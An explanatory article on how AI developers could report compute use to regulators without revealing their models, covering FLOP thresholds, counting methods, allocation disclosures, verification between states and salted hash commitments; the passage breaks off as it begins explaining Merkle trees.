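# Reporting AI Compute Use to a Regulator Without Revealing the Model

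## What a confidential compute report is and who needs it

A confidential compute report is a record that an AI developer gives a regulator to show how much computing power ("compute") it used, over what period and on which model, without revealing the model. The report contains usage totals and hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and in stronger designs the chips that did the work sign it. The idea of checking AI rules through such records goes back to a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. These reports might be useful to a national authority enforcing its country's AI law, or to a government that has signed an AI agreement with a rival it does not trust.

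### An invented report

A developer that has just trained a model might send this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model hash | 7c1e09b4…52d8a94f |
| Kind of work | Training |
| Chips | 10,000 |
| Chip time | 7,200,000 GPU-hours |
| Estimated computation | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Period | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Signature | e03b7a51…c6f41d20 |

The model hash stands for a very large file. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect. During training, computers run through huge amounts of data and adjust the weights bit by bit. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged.

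A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same value, changing even one weight produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the value to the file. The regulator therefore learns almost nothing from the hash alone, and the model's weights, architecture and abilities stay hidden. But if the same value appears in next month's report, or in the records of a laboratory that tested the model for safety, the regulator knows that the file is the same. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one such system, which hashes the weights once at startup and repeats the value in every signed statement about the model's answers.

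AI chips are processors that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use or reserved for one hour, so 10,000 GPUs over 30 days make 7.2 million GPU-hours. The regulator can learn the scale of a job from this figure, but it counts idle chips the same as busy ones.

The FLOP line measures the work done more closely. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The estimate assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed. Several AI laws set their thresholds in FLOP, so the regulator can see whether the model comes near one. The total does not show how the developer used the compute, because a large model trained on little data can have the same total as a small model trained on a lot.

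The period lets the regulator line up consecutive reports and notice gaps. The signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If anyone changes even one digit afterwards, the check fails. The signature proves who vouches for the figures, but the figures may still be false. A company that signs the report is answerable for them. Attestation, in which the chips themselves sign, is an attempt to remove the company's control over the figures.

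### Why the model stays secret and the computing can be counted

Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without paying for its training. The architecture is also valuable by itself, because a competitor can use a good design in its next model. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on checking AI development, gives national security as a second reason for secrecy. It cites the example of Anthropic, which held back its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 out of concern that it would help attackers break into computer systems. If the weights had leaked, attackers could have used the model anyway.

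Computing power is much harder to copy or hide than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the now-standard case for regulating AI through it. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep people from getting them, which they can hardly do with data or algorithms. Computing power can also be measured and reported in units, and only a few firms can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) repeats the argument and reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

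Sastry and colleagues go further and call computing power easy to verify. That is truer of the number of chips than of what the chips did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying compute workloads among the unsolved problems. Sastry and colleagues also warn that specialised models can pose serious risks with little computing, so a compute total is sometimes a weak guide to danger.

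### The parties

The developer trains or runs the model and makes the report. It fears that weights or design details will leak through a regulator's office, an auditor or a technician in the data centre. The regulator fears that the developer will understate its total compute, submit another model's hash or leave a building full of chips out of its reports. The regulator also has reason not to want the weights, since storing them would make it a target for thieves.

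The data-centre operator may be the developer itself or a cloud company that rents out machines. A cloud company keeps usage records for billing, which a regulator could compare with the developer's figures. But the company could lose customers if they come to think it watches their work. Developers also worry about the operator because its staff can physically reach the machines that store the model weights.

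If chips sign the reports, everyone has to rely on the chip maker, which puts a secret key into each chip and certifies that the key is genuine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone who has such a key, or can certify one, could in principle sign a valid report about work that never took place. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected parts of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot access.) The chip maker also has designs to protect and takes the blame when researchers break its security.

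Outside auditors check the report on behalf of the regulator or the public. An auditor who tests a model may also want to keep the test questions secret from the developer. Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that an inquiry by the evaluator METR into a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI output, on credits that OpenAI paid for. According to the same article, California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

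### Three questions for every report

Gloria Z's essay distinguishes three things to check in such declarations: accuracy, adherence to policy and completeness. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in June 2026 as the author's own view.

Accuracy means that the declared work took place as declared. Overstating the total can help a developer cheat as much as understating it. If the training in the invented report used only 5,000 chips and the developer declared 10,000, the other 5,000 could be used for undeclared work.

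Adherence to policy means the work followed the rules. How much of this the regulator can check depends on the rule. If the law allows only models that have passed a safety test, the regulator can compare the reported hash with the tested model's. If the law requires a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the example report doesn't help, because none of its lines covers the software around the model. Each additional rule tends to require another line in the report, which could reveal something confidential.

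Completeness means that nothing is missing. An accurate report can still mislead if it leaves out work done on other chips. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1 per cent of that capacity went undeclared, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. This assumes the chips run at full speed; at the 40 per cent assumed above, it would take more than nine months. Either way, the regulator would have to account for almost every chip. Gloria Z counts this among the problems that have no settled design.

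Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly what share of their computing goes to research, safety work and customers. Verification would be divided in a similar way. Auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the reported shares, and separately that there is no computing they cannot see.

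### A national regulator and a rival state

A national regulator can demand documents, question staff and punish lies, so it does not have to rely on mathematics alone for assurance. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, rests on what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a division of labour, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The dishonest party in this setting is a firm that wants to cut corners, and it has a lot to lose if an employee exposes it.

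A report of plain totals may also be the easiest kind to require under American law. *Compute Monitoring*, an analysis in a Harvard law journal, argues that mandatory disclosure of routine compute data is likely permissible under the First Amendment, which limits what the government can force companies to say. It considers subjective or burdensome reporting harder to require.

No court can compel rival states to give each other evidence. The reporting party may be a government that controls the building housing the chips, has leverage over the chip maker and runs its own intelligence services. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the security features in current chips would hold against every state. It also notes that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. For example, a count of 10,000 chips might be uncontroversial in a report to an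 EU regulator, but a defence ministry might want to keep it secret.

Experts disagree widely on whether hardware could make such reports trustworthy between states. The board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), one of the more hopeful reports, comes from Oxford and estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include special-purpose checking hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected.

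Some recent designs are meant to work without trusting the developer's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The devices hash all the traffic. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and a separate facility checks that data without exposing it. This is more elaborate than a monthly form, and probably more than a domestic regulator with legal powers would need.

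### Practice in late 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced that it receives signed compute reports built on hashes. The closest thing in use is the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's official page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

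The form has fields for training computation in FLOP, to two significant figures, and for the number of days of chip time. Another field is for evidence of the model's authenticity. One example given is "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", which applies when the developer has already distributed the model's files. For a model that customers reach only over the internet, the example is a web address, but the developer can change the weights behind that address at any time. The form also calls for the number of weights and a general description of the architecture, some of which a confidential report would withhold.

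The provider fills in the form, which does not require a signature from the hardware. The EU's AI Office sees the contents only if it asks for them. Confidentiality is a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), officials who receive the information must protect trade secrets and keep the data secure. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

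A growing number of proposals call for more detailed records. A week after Lifland's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed company databases that would account for all computing in GPU-hours. Its sample entries include the user, chip type, model and data. Auditors could check far more with such a database than with the invented report, but it would also contain far more information that a developer might want to keep from them.

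According to FAR.AI's account of the May 2026 workshop, current methods can prove which version of a model is running, but the protected modes of today's chips typically do not suit large-scale training or running the largest models. The central figure in the invented report is the amount of computing a training run used, and the account lists evidence for that amount as a direction for future research.

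## Choosing and calculating the usage figures

A developer can report its compute use as a yes-or-no answer, a total, a set of percentages or a log of every job its chips ran. More detail lets the regulator check more kinds of rule but exposes more of the developer's business. A sensible approach is therefore to start with the rule and choose the least detailed figure that would show whether the developer has kept it.

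### Thresholds in current law

The compute thresholds now in law need only a yes or no.

| Law | Training compute above | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish safety information about the model, and a safety framework too if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
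| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

The EU's documentation form has a field for total compute, although the regulator doesn't need the total to apply the threshold. A European provider that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties as one that used 9 × 10²⁵, so a signed statement from each that it exceeded the threshold would be enough for that purpose.

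A provider whose model crosses the European compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Compute is only a loose guide to danger, and algorithms keep improving. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model trained nine months from now with half the threshold compute could match one that just reaches the threshold today.

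The measure in all three laws is the number of operations (FLOP), which the article compares to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs those operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one limit of 10²⁶ operations for training a model and another of 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. The 10,000 chips in the invented report from September could do 10¹⁹ operations per second at full speed, a tenth of the cluster limit.

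The three thresholds also leave out inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but according to the article, a widely used model can consume several orders of magnitude more compute in inference than in training. A regulator that wants to know how heavily a developer runs its models needs a separate figure, and the simplest is GPU-hours.

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as capping the share of its compute that a very large developer may spend on frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap would apply from April 2027 to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and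 colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. To enforce the cap, California would need to know whether a company had passed the FLOP threshold, how much it had spent, and what percentage of its compute went to this work, which a training total alone would not show.

### Two ways to count a training run

The first method starts from the model. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every piece of data, the usual approximation is:

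training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, for a total of two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. Training a dense model with 400 billion weights on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.44 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

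Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those weights count in the formula. If our 400-billion-weight model used 40 billion of them for each token, the total would fall to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold. The approximation also leaves out some of the arithmetic a model uses to relate the tokens of a text to each other. This part is small for short texts but can become substantial for very long ones.

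The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the calculation is:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

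That is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. The same chips would pass the European threshold after 29 days and the Californian one after 289.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs for an outsider to check, because only the developer can see it. The hypothetical 30-day run in September comes to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, enough for the systemic-risk rules to apply. At 38 per cent it comes to 9.8 × 10²⁴, and the provider would have nothing to notify.

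Calculating the total both ways and comparing the results would help, but only if the two calculations are independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needed by the number the chips could have done at full speed. If the developer uses that figure in the second formula, the result will be the same as the first formula's, including any error. A cross-check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters inside the chips, which in some designs would also sign their readings.

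The first method uses the number of weights and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret. The second uses chip counts and dates, which a cloud company already has in its billing records. The second is therefore the better basis for a confidential report, with the first reserved for an auditor. Even the total alone reveals something about the model, because anyone who can guess the amount of training data can use the total to estimate the size of a dense model.

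### Choices that move the total

According to the same law article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and everything done to the model afterwards.

The laws cover a wider range of activities, though the range differs between them. The EU AI Act's explanation of its threshold includes all activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that another AI model has written, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.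 In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

An invented developer might have these entries in its books for one model:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Failed runs and small experiments | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

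The final run alone used 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding the later training that California names brings the total to 9.4 × 10²⁵, still below the state's threshold. Adding the synthetic data, which the EU names and California does not, brings it to 1.06 × 10²⁶, and adding the failed runs brings it to 1.26 × 10²⁶. The measurements are undisputed, but whether this model has passed 10²⁶ operations depends on how the rule is read.

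**Failed runs.** An abandoned run contributes nothing to the final weights, but the developer may have learned from it how to do the next one. Neither law mentions failed runs. The hardware method counts their compute unless someone subtracts it, while the model method leaves it out. Compute from small experiments is even harder to assign, because one experiment may inform several later models and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

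**Synthetic data.** A developer can look up the compute used to generate synthetic data if it generated the data itself, but probably not if it bought or downloaded the data. Developers also filter out some generated text before training, and a rule should specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts.

**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning can continue for years after release, and another company may do it. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with this through a second threshold. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model rather than a derivative of the original. Without a rule like this, a reporting system must either let the total grow indefinitely or reset it to zero.

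**Repeated operations.** Chips have limited memory, so developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward calculation, they do eight operations per weight and token instead of six. This raises the total for the run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4.6 × 10²⁵ without changing the finished model. Chips also repeat a smaller amount of work when one fails and training resumes from the last saved copy.

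**Number precision.** Chips work faster on less precise numbers. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers typically does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A developer that trains in 8-bit at 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak in the formula, reports about half the true total. Some advertised speeds are twice what a chip can normally reach because they assume that half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, so work still counts towards its total if a developer changes the number format.

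**Chip types.** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. These chips do different amounts of work per hour, so adding up raw chip hours makes little sense. The usual remedy is to convert everything into hours on a reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 per hour, 96,000 hours on it become 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. But a ratio that suits training may be wrong for generating text, because training mostly needs fast arithmetic, while generating text often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

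A good counting rule should be easy to apply and hard to game, and it shouldn't penalise safety work. These aims can conflict. Counting safety tests towards a threshold gives a developer near it a reason to test less, but exempting them gives developers a reason to label other work as safety testing. Reporting safety work as a separate figure, included in the total but not counted towards the threshold, would remove the reason to test less and give an auditor a figure to check for mislabelled work.

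Splitting up work is another way to stay under a limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call splitting or altering jobs to avoid regulation "compute structuring". They derive a detection method from what cloud companies could realistically observe, and conclude that detection is likely feasible. A cumulative total for each model, as in the EU, makes the simplest kind of splitting pointless if the regulator can tell which jobs contributed to which model.

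### Compute allocation disclosures

A training total covers only one model. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published two linked proposals for companies to account for everything their chips do. Lifland argued for "verified compute allocation disclosures", and Dean and Larsen followed with a procedure. All three want companies to begin "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

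Lifland mainly argues that limits on training miss much of what drives progress. If a rule delays large training runs but doesn't limit research, developers accumulate better algorithms that they can apply all at once when the regulator approves the next run. In the meantime, someone could steal those algorithms. To slow this accumulation, a regulator would have to limit the compute used for research, most of which never appears in any model's training total. Lifland also argues that almost any rule on AI development, including one that only requires safeguards, needs an account of all the compute, because a company could otherwise ignore the rule on chips nobody monitors. Lifland states medium confidence in these arguments.

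The procedure of Dean and Larsen begins with the company database described earlier. Besides the chip type and GPU-hours, the entry for each job would give the time window and details that depend on the kind of work:

- For research and development, the log names the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It also links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
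- For customer use, it gives the account, the model and the number of tokens, and records whether the output later went into training.
- For internal use of AI models, it gives much the same details, with links to any research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring, it names the model that does the checking and links to the work it checks.

The company would also keep transcripts of what people and models wrote, except where a customer's contract forbids storing them.

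Next the company converts all hours to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen define "capabilities" work broadly, to include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any safety research that also makes models more capable. They admit that a crisp definition is hard and that many cases are borderline. The company must also estimate how much of its hardware stood idle, including spares and newly delivered racks.

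Their two example disclosures show one company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

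The second line counts as capabilities work, which brings that share to 66 per cent before the change and 20 per cent after it. (Dean and Larsen describe the line as part of customer use, but the columns add up to 100 only if it is separate.) The line is meant to stop a company from using customers' requests to produce its training data and recording the compute as sales. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent disaster, and would use the year to prepare a more durable policy.

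Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with the method, the chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that are not capabilities work. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to its size.

The sample takes little work and is a fairly strong check. If mislabelled projects account for 10 per cent of the compute in this group, the chance that at least one of 30 draws hits such a project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If they account for only 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 45 per cent for one disclosure, but a hit is nearly certain over a year of disclosures made every two weeks. A hit exposes the mislabelling only if a reader can recognise it from the project's description, and a company that mislabels projects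 will presumably write descriptions that conceal it.

An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial reports or under a dedicated law. Executives could still lie, and staff could run a scheme without the leadership's knowledge. But a chief executive liable for the figures would probably have them checked internally first.

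Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would survive a serious attempt to cheat, particularly once companies came under real pressure to slow down. They worry most about computing obtained from outside the company and capabilities work labelled as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. That figure is a rough first guess about an auditing system that nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

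An error of that size would be tolerable for a domestic cap. If it means 6 per cent of a developer's total compute, one that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities work might really be using 21 per cent. This is a serious breach, but still far below the 66 per cent in the example without a cap.

Sorting jobs may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Deciding what counts as "capabilities work" is at least partly a judgement, so the First Amendment may make it harder to require companies to report that figure than a plain total. Alternatives can be even more subjective. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal, considers a system that would let companies advance if they showed that the risk was low. It calls a well-run version ideal, but finds the system more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence because risk assessments are subjective.

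### The split in Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic has already published part of such a breakdown for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, reports its spending on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the total at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, which works out to less than $3 billion.

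The split broadly fits the first of Dean and Larsen's examples, where customers get about a fifth and research about two thirds. It cannot confirm the example, because the filing reports spending rather than computing. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, and if one charges twice as much as another for the same work, the share of spending differs from the share of computing. The split also doesn't separate work that makes models more capable from work that makes them safer, and a cap like Dean and Larsen's would need that distinction.

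The trend over time is also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which would make inference 40 per cent of the two combined. It derived the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, treating the whole cost of sales as inference. The customers' share seems to have fallen since then, but the difference may come from the method.

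The filing does show that a large developer can divide its computing bill between research and customers and report the split in a document for which it is liable under securities law. That removes one practical objection to allocation disclosures. The filing also explains why developers might resist them. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and compete with it, may gain insight into its business and compute needs. Anthropic would be unlikely to welcome rules that gave all its competitors similar information every two weeks.

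### Whether totals can hold rival states to an agreement

The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Cankaya, lead author of the design that records traffic on data-centre cables, doubts that these figures would be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for an agreement between hostile states such as the United States and China, argues that neither a model's training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would be enough to guard against secret AI development or use.

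The reason lies in the rules such states might agree on, which in the draft's examples include registering every model during and after training, running only approved models, and banning certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns or helping unapproved users with biological weapons. A government could break the last rule with an approved model on declared chips. Neither its training total nor its split between training and inference would change, because a propaganda campaign and a customer service line can use identical amounts of compute. According to the draft, this is the hardest violation to catch, and a system able to detect it could also detect secret training or the use of unapproved models.

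Cankaya would therefore use such cable devices to record evidence of every job, down to each pass of data through a model, and link it to the hardware and the time. The other state would have only a random sample of these hashed records checked. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time, so random checks are enough to deter it if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain.

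Allocation disclosures partly answer this objection. The public sees only percentages, but the auditor works from a log of jobs and can look up which model ran, for which account and, in most cases, what it wrote. That is much closer to Cankaya's records than to a bare total. The important difference is that the company's own software writes the log. A domestic auditor can check the log against invoices and staff interviews, and can go to court if necessary. But if a government is suspected of cheating together with its companies, as the draft assumes, the same people control the log, the invoices and the court.

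The error estimate also looks different in this setting, because a margin that a national regulator could accept would leave a rival state room for a very large secret training run every three months. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $600 million, more than the $433 million that Anthropic spent in the whole of 2023. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $600 million would buy 300 million GPU-hours. On chips like those in the invented report, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about four times the Californian threshold and 400 times the strict limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's proposed treaty.

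Totals would still be useful in a simpler agreement. If two states agreed only to limit how much computing each devotes to AI, the total would be the quantity they had limited, and the difficulty would be finding chips that the other side had not declared. A total does less to show whether the states are complying as an agreement regulates more of what models do. Cankaya's alternative, however, requires guarded data centres, new devices on the cables and the screening of millions of jobs a day. In the draft, Cankaya sets a target of less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, and asks readers whether recording every job is trying to do too much.

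## Identifying a model by its hash

The model hash in a compute report must stop the developer from later substituting a different file, without letting the regulator work out what the original file contains. Cryptographers call a published value with both properties a commitment. A plain hash has the first property, but it has the second only if nobody could guess the file's contents.

### Binding and hiding

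Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the usual definition. A commitment scheme is a procedure that takes a message and a random value and returns a commitment:

commitment = Commit(message; random value)

The developer publishes the commitment and keeps the message and the random value private. It can later "open" the commitment by revealing both, and anyone can then repeat the procedure and check that the result matches the published commitment. The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly open one commitment to two different messages, and hiding if the commitment leaks nothing about the message.

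For example, an insurance company might use a secret model to approve or deny claims. After the model passes an audit, a published commitment ties the company to it, and customers can demand proof that the same model handled their claims. The commitment must be binding, so that the company can't switch models after the audit, and hiding, so that competitors can't learn about the model from it.

The simplest commitment built from a hash function is:

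commitment = H(salt, data)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the salt is a random number that the developer keeps secret. Binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so collisions must exist. But the best general method of finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²¹ years at 10 billion attempts per second.

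The salt also needs a fixed length. Otherwise the developer could claim that the last few bytes of the salt were the first few bytes of the data, and so open one commitment to two different files.

*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a scheme in which a company uses such a value to commit to its model. A regulator then checks that the model meets a requirement such as fairness and that the commitment belongs to that model. The company and regulator run these checks using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. If the checks succeed, the regulator signs the commitment, and the company gives it to customers who want a certified prediction.

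### Guessing the file behind a hash

A plain hash is enough to hide the trained weights of a secret model, because there are too many possibilities to guess. A terabyte of weights at two bytes each is 500 billion numbers. Even if an attacker knew all but a million of them, and each of the rest had only two equally likely values, there would be 2^1,000,000 combinations to try. Weights from before training are easier to guess, because software usually generates them from a short number called a seed. Someone who guessed the architecture and the seed could generate the same weights and check them against the hash.

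An architecture file is much easier. It is short, and most of its entries are conventional. An attacker who wants to know a competitor's design might consider these options:

| Setting | Plausible values |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | 100 |
| Width of the layers | 40 |
| Number of experts (blocks of weights in a mixture-of-experts model) | 25 |
| Experts used for each token | 20 |
| Number of different tokens the model knows | 20 |

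Multiplying these gives 40 million configurations. The attacker writes out each one as a file, hashes it and compares the result with the published value. At 10¹⁰ hashes per second, this takes:

(4 × 10⁷) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 0.004 seconds

A single good graphics card can reach about that speed on very short files. Longer files take more time, but the whole search would probably still finish within a second. The attacker does not need a weakness in the hash function, because the search never works backwards from the hash. The attacker does need to know the exact file format, since one extra space would change the hash. A public reporting standard would specify that format and so make the attack easier.

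A 256-bit random salt stops this attack. The attacker would have to try each configuration with up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) salts, which would take about 4 × 10⁵⁹ years per configuration at the same speed. A short salt is much weaker. With 32 bits, one card could try every salt with all 40 million configurations in about 200 days, and 10,000 cards, which an AI company or a government may well have, could do it in half an hour.

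The developer must keep the salt secret, because an attacker who has it can include it in every guess. In password storage, by contrast, the salt usually sits next to the hash and does not need to be secret. The developer should also use a separate salt for each item it commits to. If the architecture and the training settings share one salt, opening the commitment to the settings reveals that salt and exposes the architecture to guessing.

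In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposes hashing, without salts, a record of the entire training process, including the number of layers and their sizes. Salts matter less there than in a confidential report because the inspector sees the architecture anyway. But Berghoff also writes that the intermediate hashes leak nothing about the training data, which is true only of data that nobody can guess. If one item is a well-known news article, anyone who has its hash and knows the format can confirm that the developer used it.

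Guessing is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model, hash it and check whether the same value appears in a report. If a company runs a competitor's open model and reports its unsalted hash, any reader of the report could find out.

A regulator may want to identify a model by its hash, for example to spot an open model that failed a safety test. With a salted commitment, it would have to ask the developer to reveal the salt. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests attaching a hash of the weights to each use of a model, so that users can tell the model from an imitation without the weights being exposed.

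A rule that requires plain hashes for open models and allows them for secret ones could expose how a developer used a secret model. Nobody can guess the weights while they are secret, but they may later be released or stolen. Anyone with the weights and the old reports could then work out when the developer had used the model and how much.

A two-step commitment avoids this problem and is still practical. The developer calculates a plain hash of the model, then publishes H(salt, model hash). To let the regulator compare the model with a list of known ones, the developer reveals only the salt and the plain hash, 64 bytes in total. It doesn't have to show the weights or hash the whole file again.

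### Checking one piece of a large file

If the developer hashes a terabyte of weights as a single file, it can open the commitment only by showing all of them. A Merkle tree lets it show a small part instead. With four pieces, A, B, C and D, the developer builds the tree as follows:

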